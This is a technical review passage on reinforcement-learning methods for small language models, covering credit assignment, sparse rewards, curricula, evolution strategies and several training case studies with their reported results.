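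The choice of reset point explains part of SRPO's advantage. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, judged that about half of the 7B model's resets on programming tasks came at or before the first real error. At least one of four continuations from those points succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% for resets that came after the error. A small model may be worse at finding its own mistakes, which would make its resets closer to random, but Samanta and colleagues did not test a small model.

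In their theory, a state is improvable if some available action would raise the expected reward by at least a set amount. Good reset points matter most when such states are rare. If only one state in ten is improvable, resetting to those states alone cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about 100 and makes each update about ten times as effective. But if the model fails from every point it reaches, whatever it does next, no state is improvable and the algorithm makes no update.

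### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

Agents often reach the same state in different rollouts, which gives an algorithm another way to credit individual actions. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) compares the rewards that followed each action taken from the same observed state. It adds this comparison to GRPO's advantage for the whole rollout and needs no extra continuations.

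With few rollouts, this comparison can mislead. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight rollouts. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. One takes action B and happens to succeed. The mean reward is 0.875, so each success gets a step advantage of +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. Action A's average is −0.05 and action B's is +0.38. The update therefore favours B based on a single attempt, although A succeeded in about 86% of its attempts.

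Such lopsided comparisons rose from 9% to 28% of the repeated states during training, as the policy improved and concentrated on fewer actions. Li and colleagues' method, ECPO, pulls the estimated value of rarely tried actions towards the average for that state. It also gives the comparison less weight when rewards vary mostly among rollouts that took the same action. In the example, the basic formulas cut B's extra credit from +0.38 to about +0.03, entirely through the reduced weight. Pulling B's value towards the average does not lower its credit here, because the method then rescales the differences between actions. The implementation sets a minimum weight for some states, so the reduction can be smaller in practice.

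*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) weights the reward for each action by how much more probable the model finds that action once it knows the final outcome. When a rollout ends, the algorithm computes each action's probability in the original context and again with the outcome added to the prompt. An action whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 has a ratio of 2. Dividing this by the rollout's average ratio, say 1.25, gives the action a weight of 1.6. The algorithm multiplies the final reward by that weight before comparing actions from the same state. The weights indicate which actions fit the outcome, but Chakrabarti and Indurthi caution that they do not measure what caused it.

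Both studies trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates:

| Study | Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarti and Indurthi | GRPO | 77.9% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| | GiGPO | 90.9% | 94.3% | 73.8% | 78.4% |
| | RELACE | 96.4% | 97.7% | 79.4% | 82.3% |
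| Li and colleagues | GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 52.6% | 66.1% |
| | GiGPO | 87.5% | 90.8% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| | ECPO | 92.7% | 91.9% | 71.9% | 74.7% |

The evidence that poor credit assignment holds back small models in particular is weak. If it did, finer credit should help the 1.5B model more than the 7B model. RELACE beats GRPO on ALFWorld by 18 percentage points at 1.5B and 14 at 7B, but it multiplies the odds of success by similar amounts at the two sizes, about 7.5 and 8.3 on ALFWorld and 1.55 at both sizes on WebShop. ECPO does help the smaller model more even when measured by odds, multiplying them by 4.7 at 1.5B and 3.3 at 7B on ALFWorld, and by 2.3 and 1.5 on WebShop. The baselines are also uncertain, since the two GRPO scores for the 1.5B model on WebShop differ by 19 points, more than twice RELACE's gain.

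In Li and colleagues' tests of the 1.5B model on ALFWorld, drawing more rollouts helped more than calibrating the credit. GiGPO scored 71.9% with groups of four rollouts, 87.5% with eight and 90.6% with ten. Calibrating the credit with ECPO added about four to five points at each group size. Larger groups use more computation, but they supply more successes and more evidence about each action.

Before training, the 1.5B model already succeeded on 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 5.2% of WebShop tasks with a simple prompt. If all tasks were equally difficult, about 28% and 35% of groups of eight rollouts, respectively, would contain at least one success. These methods have nothing to compare in a group without a success. In RELACE, a final reward of zero makes the weighted reward of every action in the rollout zero, whatever the weights are.

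### A search task with no initial successes

Prakash and Buvanesh tested what happens when a small model never succeeds. They gave Qwen2.5 1.5B a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the centre to a named end point. Their hard graphs had ten branches of length ten. A model can solve them by following one branch after another in its written reasoning until it reaches the right end point, but the untrained model never did.

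A variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation learned nothing, as expected. Three methods meant for hard problems also failed:

- VinePPO had no credit to assign, because the continuations failed from every intermediate point. Drawing more of them did not help.
- Progress Rewards estimates the value of each step with a separate model, called a prover. Provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs gave nonzero credit about half the time or more, but the small model's responses broke down into repeated words and characters.
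- Best-of-N training encourages varied attempts by rewarding the model for at least one success among several. When failure is almost certain, the method gives failed attempts very large negative weights, and these also led to repetitive text. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept training stable, but the model still learned nothing.

The failure of Progress Rewards is the most surprising, because the provers did supply successes. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the small model. A step that helps a capable prover finish may not help a model that can't carry out the later steps.

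All four algorithms worked on small graphs with three branches of length three, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. Finer credit was useful once the model had some successes. VinePPO needed fewer updates than the GRPO variant on these graphs, although its extra continuations made each update roughly five times slower.

The researchers then returned to the GRPO variant and mixed easier graphs into the training set in equal proportion:

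| Easier graphs in the mixture | Did the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Two branches of length five | No |
| Five branches of length two | No |
| Five branches of length five | Yes |
| All three kinds | Yes |

The mixture that included medium graphs, which have five branches of length five, brought the model to about 85% on the hard graphs. A model trained only on the medium graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones. A 1.5B model therefore had enough capacity for the task and could learn it from outcome rewards alone.

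However, more successes were not enough. Easier problems help when solving them requires the skill that the hard problems need, and in the two failed mixtures it did not. The model learned to solve all the easy graphs, so about half its attempts earned a reward. On graphs with two branches, it learned to check only two before answering. On graphs with branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer directly and never needed to backtrack. Something similar may have happened in Countdown, where every run on three-number puzzles alone kept using the format shortcut.

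Including every available difficulty level avoids having to guess which one will work. But suitable easier versions are harder to find for mathematics or programming problems than for graph puzzles, which researchers can make any size. Prakash and Buvanesh also used only one model and implemented several methods themselves because no official code existed. In a shorter account of the project, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) add that supervised training on a stronger model's solutions also helped.

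### Successes before credit

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a model needs before it learns a rare action. They trained tiny models, mostly of 10.7 million parameters, on text puzzles in which a familiar tool such as a key usually opens a chest. After the key fails twice, switching tools is often better. They controlled how often the training data showed that switch, then applied GRPO with a final reward.

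The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups containing at least one success with the new action, calculated before training. The chance of learning the switch was 10% at about 10 such groups, 50% at 35 and 90% at 80. If the threshold of 35 applied to a larger model with groups of eight, that model would need about 450 groups for an even chance of learning at a success rate of 1%, 4,400 at 0.1% and more than 400,000 at 0.001%. The threshold is specific to this puzzle world and rose two- to threefold with a lower learning rate.

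When the total number of attempts was fixed, smaller groups worked better. Nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of 4, but only one of ten did with groups of 256, because several successes in the same group add little. Larger groups helped small models escape the shortcut in Countdown, which is consistent with this result because those groups came with more attempts in total.

Most runs learned the switch for all nine tested rules or for none. Runs that failed made the switch even rarer, as early commitment would, but most were on a plateau that more training could overcome. When the researchers continued training from failed runs, 21 of 30 learned the switch. Where the switch was so rare that none of 30 runs had learned it, 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as much training.

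The model also became more likely to switch tools in situations where it had not tried switching. In one run, it never used the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. This may be why medium graphs helped with hard ones, since success on problems within the model's reach can strengthen a skill that makes the first success on a harder problem possible.

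Methods that divide up a final reward cannot produce that first success. When its success rate is near zero, a small model needs easier problems that use the same skill, partial credit that leads towards a full solution, or many more attempts. Once the model sometimes succeeds, finer credit can speed up learning, as VinePPO did on the small graphs.

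## Searching over weights instead of answers

GRPO explores by sampling several answers from one set of weights and making some of their tokens more probable. Evolution strategies (ES) instead explore by adding small random changes to the weights, scoring each altered model on its answers, and moving the original weights towards the changes that scored well. Each altered model follows one consistent policy through a whole response, so ES doesn't have to divide credit among tokens.

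If searching over weights raises the score of a small model that stays near zero under policy-gradient training, then the model's capacity was not what held its score down. But random weight changes that help a small model may be rare, in which case weight search has its own sparse-reward problem.

### One update, step by step

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to train all the weights of models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each update has four steps:

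1. Draw a random number ε for every weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiply it by 0.001, and add it to the weight. Doing this 30 times gives 30 altered models.
2. Let each altered model answer the training problems, always choosing the most probable token. Differences in score then come from the weights and not from luck in sampling.
3. Subtract the mean of the 30 scores from each score and divide by their standard deviation. The result is z.
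4. Update every weight, using N = 30 and α = 0.0005:

new weight = old weight + α × (1/N) × sum of (z × ε)

Here is the calculation for one weight and four altered models:

| Score | z | ε for this weight | z × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.34 | −1.0 | +1.34 |
| 12% | −0.45 | +0.5 | −0.22 |
| 14% | +0.45 | −0.2 | −0.09 |
| 16% | +1.34 | +1.2 | +1.61 |

The products average +0.66, so the weight rises by 0.00033. Most of each random change has nothing to do with the score, and the algorithm relies on averaging over many models and updates to cancel that part out. It therefore has to assign credit among billions of weights instead of thousands of tokens.

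Right answers are as rare at the start of ES as they are in ordinary sampling. At a success rate of 0.1%, 30 models answering 200 puzzles each produce about six right answers, the same as 6,000 ordinary rollouts. If all 30 models score the same, ES makes no update, just as a zero-advantage group produces none.

### Countdown from 0.5B upwards

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with policy gradients on Countdown. The first version of the paper used PPO from *TinyZero* and GRPO from a similar small project. A revision in February 2026 added runs with VERL, a widely used training library, including Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 test puzzles, in percent:

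| Model | Before | PPO, first version | GRPO, first version | GRPO, VERL | Dr. GRPO, VERL | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
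| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |

Policy gradients can train the 0.5B model. In the VERL runs, GRPO took it to 13.0%, and the 0.9-point gap between Dr. GRPO and ES is within the test's sampling error. The first policy-gradient baselines therefore failed because of their implementation or settings, and their failure doesn't show that ES can train a model that policy gradients can't. An example in the paper shows a reward of 1.1 for a correct, well-formatted answer, so the failed runs may have converged on outputs that earned only a format reward of 0.1, but Qiu and colleagues do not report what those models wrote.

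ES kept a clear lead at 1.5B and 3B. Every method had the same number of scored responses. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) estimates that a GRPO response takes four times as much computation as an ES response, because GRPO also runs a reference model and a backward pass. The comparison therefore did not favour ES on compute. Whether it favoured ES on tuning is harder to judge. ES used one setting throughout, and the first baselines used the best of four settings for each model, but the VERL runs used a single default setting.

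ES also gave more consistent results when Qiu and colleagues trained a 7B model to give short answers, with a reward based only on length. With little or no drift penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense, but ES did not. The final reward also varied about 15 times less between runs with ES than with GRPO. The researchers did not repeat this test on a small model.

### A replication with stronger baselines

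Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same ES code against GRPO from VERL and got a different ranking. GRPO won seven of eight comparisons across two small models and four mathematics tasks. The Countdown scores, in percent, show how much the baseline matters:

| Study | Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | Qwen2.5 1.5B, ES | Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | Llama 3.2 1B, ES |
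|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 27.8 | 37.3 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 15.2 |

Abdi and colleagues report the best validation score during training, which inflates the results of both methods. This cannot explain the Llama results, because ES scored about the same in both studies while GRPO scored two and a half times as high in the second. The lead of ES at 1.5B is therefore probably due at least partly to a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues did not test a 0.5B model.

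They also found that the 1.5B model lost about a tenth of its accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, as ES training on Countdown continued, while GRPO caused no such loss. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that this is a general problem. In their runs, ES moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO did, but scores on other tasks mostly held steady. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on 200 training examples. Most of the weight movement may be harmless, since according to their summary, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) describes much of it as a random walk in directions that barely affect the reward.

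Ba and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and coverage when they compared GRPO and ES with matched computation. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K and averaged its scores over six benchmarks. GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 44.1% to 47.1% but lowered pass@32 from 78.6% to 77.0%. ES raised both scores from the same starting points, to 45.9% and 80.4%. Qwen2.5 1.5B showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

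Part of their explanation is that a population of different models is more likely to solve a problem at least once than a single model with the same average success rate, given the same number of attempts. For example, if two models solve a problem 0% and 40% of the time, one attempt from each has a 40% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 36% for two attempts by a model with a 20% success rate. However, ES trains a single central model, so this advantage lasts only if the update preserves it.

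### How often a random change helps

Gan and Isola measured solution density, the probability that a random change to a model's weights raises its score by at least a chosen margin. They made 500 altered versions of each of several Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and counted how many at least matched the original's score. On GSM8K, the share rose from 0% for the 0.5B model to 64% for the 32B model. On Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%. The 8% figure is unreliable because the 0.5B model solves only about one Countdown puzzle in a thousand, so an altered version can match or miss that score by luck.

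In the same paper, GRPO raised the 0.5B model's GSM8K score from 39.9% to 48.4%, so training could reach better weights even though none of 500 random changes found them. The paper describes small models as sitting on local maxima of accuracy, surrounded by worse models, but these are not local optima that would trap training.

A simple approximation shows how ES can work in such a place. Suppose a random change shifts the score by a × luck − b, where luck is drawn from a standard normal distribution, a measures how steeply the score can rise nearby, and b is the average damage from adding noise. A change helps only if luck exceeds b/a. If b is three times a, about one change in 740 helps. But ES subtracts the population's mean score, which removes b, so it can learn from how the changes differ even when they all lower the score.

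Under the same approximation, density depends on the size of the change. For small changes, halving the size halves a but cuts b to a quarter, and about 7% of changes then help. Gan and Isola used one noise scale for all model sizes in these measurements, so small models may have fewer good solutions nearby or may tolerate less noise. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) favours an explanation like the second, in which random search succeeds when a wide region of weights produces the behaviour. Its search on GSM8K used several noise scales and found improved models around 12 of 18 starting models.

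Prior training matters as well as size. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue simple curves. After training on many types of curve, random changes to its weights produced varied continuations, some close to the right one. Without that training, random changes produced nothing useful.

### Random guessing with a vote

If helpful changes are common enough, a model may not need step-by-step training at all. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 random changes to the original weights, scores each altered model on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50 and lets them vote on each test answer. The table gives Countdown accuracy, in percent:

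| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.7 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 44.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 |

RandOpt scores higher than the other methods at 1.5B and above, but all three kinds of step-by-step training beat it at 0.5B. Voting may have contributed to its low score at 0.5B. It helps only when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, and adding a 50-way vote to ES lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy from 14.9% to 11.2%.

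For larger models, the comparison favors RandOpt because it votes over 50 answers, while the other methods in the table answer only once. With 50 votes each, PPO, GRPO and ES reached about 79% on OLMo 3 7B, much closer to RandOpt's 85%. Training one model on the answers of the 50 selected models removes the extra computation at test time. On GSM8K, a 1.5B model trained this way scored 74.9%, compared with 72.1% for GRPO. But GRPO reached 80.4% with the same 1.5B model in Abdi and colleagues' tests. *Iterative RandOpt*, a follow-up from the same project, repeats the search from the model trained on the selected models' answers.

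Gan and Isola say they matched total computation, and their listed settings are roughly consistent with this. Their formulas give totals of about 2.0 million for RandOpt and ES and 1.1 million for PPO, in units of the model's parameter count times the sequence length. GRPO's total is 1.6 million if its batch of 1,024 counts responses, or 13 million if it counts questions. The quality of the baselines is a bigger concern. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.0% on Countdown after their GRPO training, whereas Qiu and colleagues got 46.9% from GRPO with the same model. Gan is an author of both papers, so neither is independent confirmation of the other's results.

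A high RandOpt score also does not show that the random changes improved the model's reasoning. On GSM8K, 19.0% of the 3B model's test answers became correct only because their format changed, and another 12.3% became correct because the answer itself changed. RandOpt raised the 0.5B model's score from 39.9% to 54.1%, even though none of the 500 altered models in the density test had scored as well as the original. Altered models that are each worse than the original can still outscore it by voting if their errors differ.

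*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) pursues this explanation by leaving the weights alone and adding a fixed random bias to the model's score for each token, then selecting and voting as before. This matches or beats random weight changes on most reasoning tasks, so the gains do not require improved weights nearby. Lžičař, in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, adds that good models may still be hard to find even when they are densely packed. Lžičař ran tests on a 7B model, choosing the altered models before seeing the test puzzles. Searching only a few directions beat a full search in two cases and lost in two.

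### Weight search needs more attempts around small models

Ba and colleagues tested directly whether smaller models need a wider search. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with different numbers of altered models per update. The table gives the average training reward after 300 updates:

| Altered models per update | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.828 | 0.890 |
| 16 | 0.494 | 0.839 | 0.900 |
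| 32 | 0.525 | 0.845 | 0.900 |
| 64 | 0.529 | 0.844 | 0.903 |

With eight altered models, the 0.5B model's score fell from 0.478 at update 100 as training continued. It needed 32 altered models to come within 0.01 of its result with 64, while the two larger models needed only 16. The smaller model would be expected to need fewer, since it has fewer weights and therefore fewer directions to search. The 3B model had less room to improve, which may explain some of its smaller differences.

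These results fit the scarcity explanation better than the idea that weight search overcomes a limit of policy gradients in small models. On Countdown, well-implemented PPO, GRPO and ES all raised the 0.5B model's score from near zero to between 13% and 15%. Capacity does not explain why they stopped there, because Gupta's 0.5B model solved 56% of its Countdown test puzzles after supervised training on examples of search and then reinforcement learning. The puzzles differed, but the gap is large. A better starting policy helped far more than moving the randomness from tokens to weights.

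At 1.5B parameters, weight search has not yet found a policy that policy gradients could not match. The best ES score on Countdown is 53.0%, while the 1.5B models that Park and colleagues trained for much longer with GRPO averaged 82% on four-number puzzles.

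## Single projects that stalled and single projects that succeeded

A report on a single training project can show that an outcome is possible but seldom why it happened, because developers usually change several things between runs and have the budget to run each version only once. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B model on AppWorld, and their early runs levelled off at a success rate of about 47%. The server that ran the simulated apps was silently corrupting some episodes, so the plateau could easily have been mistaken for the model's limit. After they stabilized the server, comparable training recipes reached 73% to 74%, a bigger gain than they got from any change to the training method.

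### Software repair at 14B

Verma's 2026 book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes six attempts to teach a 14B model to fix bugs from SWE-bench. The model issued commands inside a sealed container and trained on about 280 problems. In the first attempt, it earned a reward only if the repaired code passed its tests. Within 30 updates, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens.

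Later versions added a drift penalty, a technique to limit entropy loss, and partial credit for actions such as running commands and producing a code change. The partial credit got rid of groups with uniform rewards and kept the run going, but it rewarded activity whether or not it helped fix the bug. The sixth version remained stable until Verma stopped it at update 146. Its entropy fell much more slowly, but the reward stayed flat, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test.

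Verma considers the sparse reward the most serious cause, followed by the misdirected partial credit and the model's limited capacity. He ranks the small number of problems and the lack of credit for individual steps lower. This ranking is a judgement, because no run isolated any of these causes. Verma set out to change one thing per version, but the sixth version changed the learning rate, its schedule, the two stabilizing terms, and the number of turns the agent could take.

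Pu and colleagues succeeded with a smaller model than Verma's, which makes it harder to blame the number of parameters. They trained Qwen3.5 9B to repair software with a reward that depended on passing all the tests, plus a small penalty for producing nothing testable. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. The model could already fix almost a third of the bugs before training, and it had 5,639 training problems and up to 80 turns per attempt, compared with 10 turns in Verma's last version. Ten turns may have been too few to find and fix many bugs, which would have made successes scarce. The two projects used different models, so the comparison does not show that Verma's model could have learned the task.

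Verma recommends on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher as the solution. The book's only completed test of that method was on GSM8K, where the model was already close to its teacher and gained about one percentage point. It is therefore unknown whether distillation would have fixed the software-repair run.

### A 2B model that stalled at a high score

In *JustRL II*, the MiniCPM RL Team describes a training run that stalled even though the model often answered correctly. The team trained a 2B model that could already reason at length on about 100,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and up to 128,000 tokens per rollout. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 61% to 74% in the first 150 updates, then did not improve over the next 250.

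As progress stopped, the average response length grew from about 30,000 tokens to 50,000, and the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from around 1% to between 6% and 8%. Throughout the run, the algorithm discarded the 55% to 70% of groups that had uniform rewards and sampled more.

The team names two causes. The data contained wrong or uncheckable answers and many problems of unsuitable difficulty, and GRPO assigned credit coarsely over very long responses. A model that solves 61% of AIME problems probably solves many easier ones every time, and those groups are discarded too, so the discarded groups do not necessarily mean that successes were scarce.

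The full JustRL II recipe cleans the data and adds a critic to assign credit to individual tokens. The 2B model trained with it reached 81% after 334 updates. According to the team, the run without a critic used the same data and computation, which would make the critic responsible for the gain. However, that run peaked at the same score, and at almost the same update, as the run on the original 100,000 problems, so cleaner data may have contributed. The gain of seven percentage points is also only about two AIME problems.

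Even so, this is some of the best evidence that poor credit assignment can hold back a small model. The responses were also several times longer than those for which *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes crude credit assignment as adequate. The 74% plateau looks like suboptimal convergence, because a model of the same size and design went on to do better. Showing that poor credit assignment hurts small models more than large ones would require the same comparison at a larger size.

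### Two explanations for the apparent ceiling on small agents

Pu and colleagues argue that small open models seem to hit a ceiling under outcome rewards because of how developers train them. They count 9B and 14B models as small. The first problem, which they call "signal starvation", is the all-fail groups that small group sizes produce on hard tasks. Their remedy is to measure the model's success rate p on the hardest tasks and choose a group size from it:

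group size ≥ ln(1 − target) / ln(1 − p)

The target is the share of groups that should contain at least one success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p = 5%), only 34% of groups of 8 will contain one, and a target of 80% requires groups of 32.

They call the second problem "policy drift". AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, so a model must practise the same ones many times, and its choices can narrow as it does. Pu and colleagues identify four features of common training recipes that make this worse:

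- With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, entropy can collapse.
- When the algorithm splits a batch of rollouts into several updates, the later updates learn from text that an older policy wrote.
- Averaging the loss within each response gives each token in a long response less weight, although long attempts often contain the recoveries from error that an agent needs to learn.
- Partial credit can pull the policy towards behaviour that earns points without completing the task.

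The CANOPY recipe uses no new algorithm, but it takes a lot of compute. Before each update, the model makes 32 attempts at every training task, or 2,880 in total. The algorithm uses all of them for one update and then discards them. Every token the model wrote counts equally, and a weak penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. An attempt earns a reward only if it passes every test, and the hardest tasks stay in the training set. The main run took 90 updates, about 259,000 attempts and roughly 2,690 GPU hours.

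Training raised Qwen3 14B's success rate on AppWorld's standard test set from 22.8% to 79.5%. Allowing the trained model 100 turns instead of 50 at test time raised it further, to 83.2%. On a harder set that includes apps absent from training, the trained model scored 66.1% with 100 turns, compared with 19.7% for the untrained model.

Pu and colleagues conclude that training added abilities that the untrained model could not reach through repeated sampling. They note that the trained model solved 86.9% of the standard tasks in one run, whereas the untrained model solved 58.9% at least once in four attempts. But four attempts are too few to show much about rare solutions. The studies that found untrained models solving more problems than trained ones used hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem.

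They then retrained the 14B model six times, changing one part of the recipe each time:

| Version | Success rate on standard tests | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 79.5% | 0.217 |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 77.7% | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within each response | 74.1% | 0.140 |
| Hardest training tasks removed | 73.5% | 0.093 |
| No drift penalty | 72.5% | 0.038 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% | 0.156 |
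| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% | 0.036 |

Reducing the group size to 8 lowered performance by 16.4 points, which seems to support the scarcity explanation, but it also cut the number of training attempts to a quarter. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two effects by giving the small groups four times as many tasks per update or training them four times as long.

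Another reason for doubt is that, by the end of training, even the version with groups of 8 succeeded in about 93% of its attempts at the training tasks. Much of its disadvantage appeared only on new tasks. A larger and more varied set of attempts may produce skills that transfer better, which is a different benefit from finding a first success.

The largest drop is just as hard to interpret. Splitting each batch into two updates means the second update uses slightly outdated rollouts, but it also doubles the number of updates and halves the data behind each one, so Pu and colleagues do not attribute the loss to outdated rollouts alone. They ran each version only once, so they treat the small gap between partial credit and the final-test reward as only suggestive. That small gap is consistent with the TravelPlanner results of Wu, Sun and colleagues, in which denser rewards helped little once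 the model already had some successes.

### Restarting a 1.5B model that had levelled off

Longer training can also get a small model past a plateau. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes eight consecutive runs that began with a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The training covered mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, mostly with 16 rollouts per problem.

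Part of the obstacle was the penalty for drifting from a reference policy, which grew as the model changed until it dominated the updates. Whenever validation scores fell or levelled off, the researchers could make the current model the new reference and clear the optimizer's stored averages of past gradients. The first reset is the most informative, because they changed no other settings and the scores began to rise again. Before a later restart, they also doubled the rollouts per problem to 32, so it is impossible to say which change helped.

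By the end, average single-attempt accuracy had risen by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Only mathematics and science answers were scored strictly as right or wrong. Programming, puzzles and instruction-following had graded rewards, so the project as a whole does not test outcome rewards alone.

ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for prolonged training, reached a plateau of its own after 3,000 updates. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued training that 1.5B model in two ways, with 16 rollouts per problem and with 512:

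| Continued training | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 updates | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts, 107 updates | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 updates | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The run with 16 rollouts per group and the shorter run with 512 used similar totals, about 10 million and 11 million rollouts. The larger groups still did better on all three measures. They also wasted a smaller share of their rollouts, since 62% were in groups with mixed results, compared with 41% for groups of 16.

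Liu, Lu and colleagues explain the advantage by looking at the right answers that a group happens to miss. Right tokens outside the sample can lose probability as the sampled ones gain it. In their simplified model, a token with probability p contributes to this side effect in proportion to:

p² × (1 − p)^N

For a token with a probability of 1%, increasing the number of rollouts from 16 to 512 makes the expected contribution about 146 times smaller. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, small groups of rollouts made some correct tokens less probable, while very large groups made all of them more probable. Larger groups may therefore remedy the loss of rare solutions that He and colleagues observed, although the analysis covers a single token choice and a single update, not a whole solution.

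The experiment does not isolate this mechanism, because the 512-rollout run also had a higher learning rate and less noisy gradients: it used fewer problems per update but eight times as many rollouts in total. Across more than 10,000 test problems, the larger groups led by only a third of a percentage point at equal training computation, and some benchmarks improved under neither method. The 1.5B model had not quite reached its limit at the plateau, but the results give no evidence that a much better policy was close by.

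### Getting GPT-2 started

GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019 with up to 1.5 billion parameters, did not start learning in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used an early form of training on final answers. In this method, a model sees a few worked examples in its prompt, writes out its reasoning for thousands of new problems, and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. For problems it got wrong, it tries again with the answer in the prompt. Researchers then repeat the cycle with the improved model.

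GPT-2 could not get this process going even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that the starting model must do better than chance when given only a few examples, so it must be large enough to reason a little.

GPT-J, a 6B model, succeeded from a low starting point. At first it solved less than 1% of two-digit additions and almost none with more digits. Each training round covered 10,000 sums of one to five digits, so about 2,000 had two digits, and the model would have solved fewer than 20 of those without help. After 16 rounds, it was right 89.5% of the time overall. GPT-J did not have to learn from rare successes alone, because one-digit sums were easier problems that needed the same procedure, and the supplied answers gave it more successful attempts to learn from.

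In June 2026, Hugh Zhang reported training the 1.5B version of GPT-2 on supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning, reaching 24% on GSM8K. This is consistent with the earlier failure, because supervised examples can provide the first correct answers that prompting could not produce. The result shows that a 1.5B model of that generation can represent a policy that solves about a quarter of these word problems, which makes lack of capacity a less convincing explanation for the failure on simple sums. That argument is weaker if the earlier failure involved a smaller version of GPT-2. The 24% also reflects both stages of training, so the score alone is not enough to tell how much reinforcement learning added.

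### What the successful projects share

Most of the successful models had learned from worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's 1.5B model had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the MiniCPM model had supervised training on long reasoning, and GPT-2 had trained on its supervised examples. Pu and colleagues used no examples from AppWorld, but they started from a finished Qwen3 model. Xu and colleagues note that Qwen3 models of that size learned from a larger teacher. DeepSeek's 7B runs fit the same pattern, since the one that worked started from a model specialised in mathematics.

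Worked examples are not always necessary. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning on early versions of a model could match supervised training on GSM8K without any reference reasoning to imitate. The model's existing ability to find some right answers, however acquired, matters more than worked examples.

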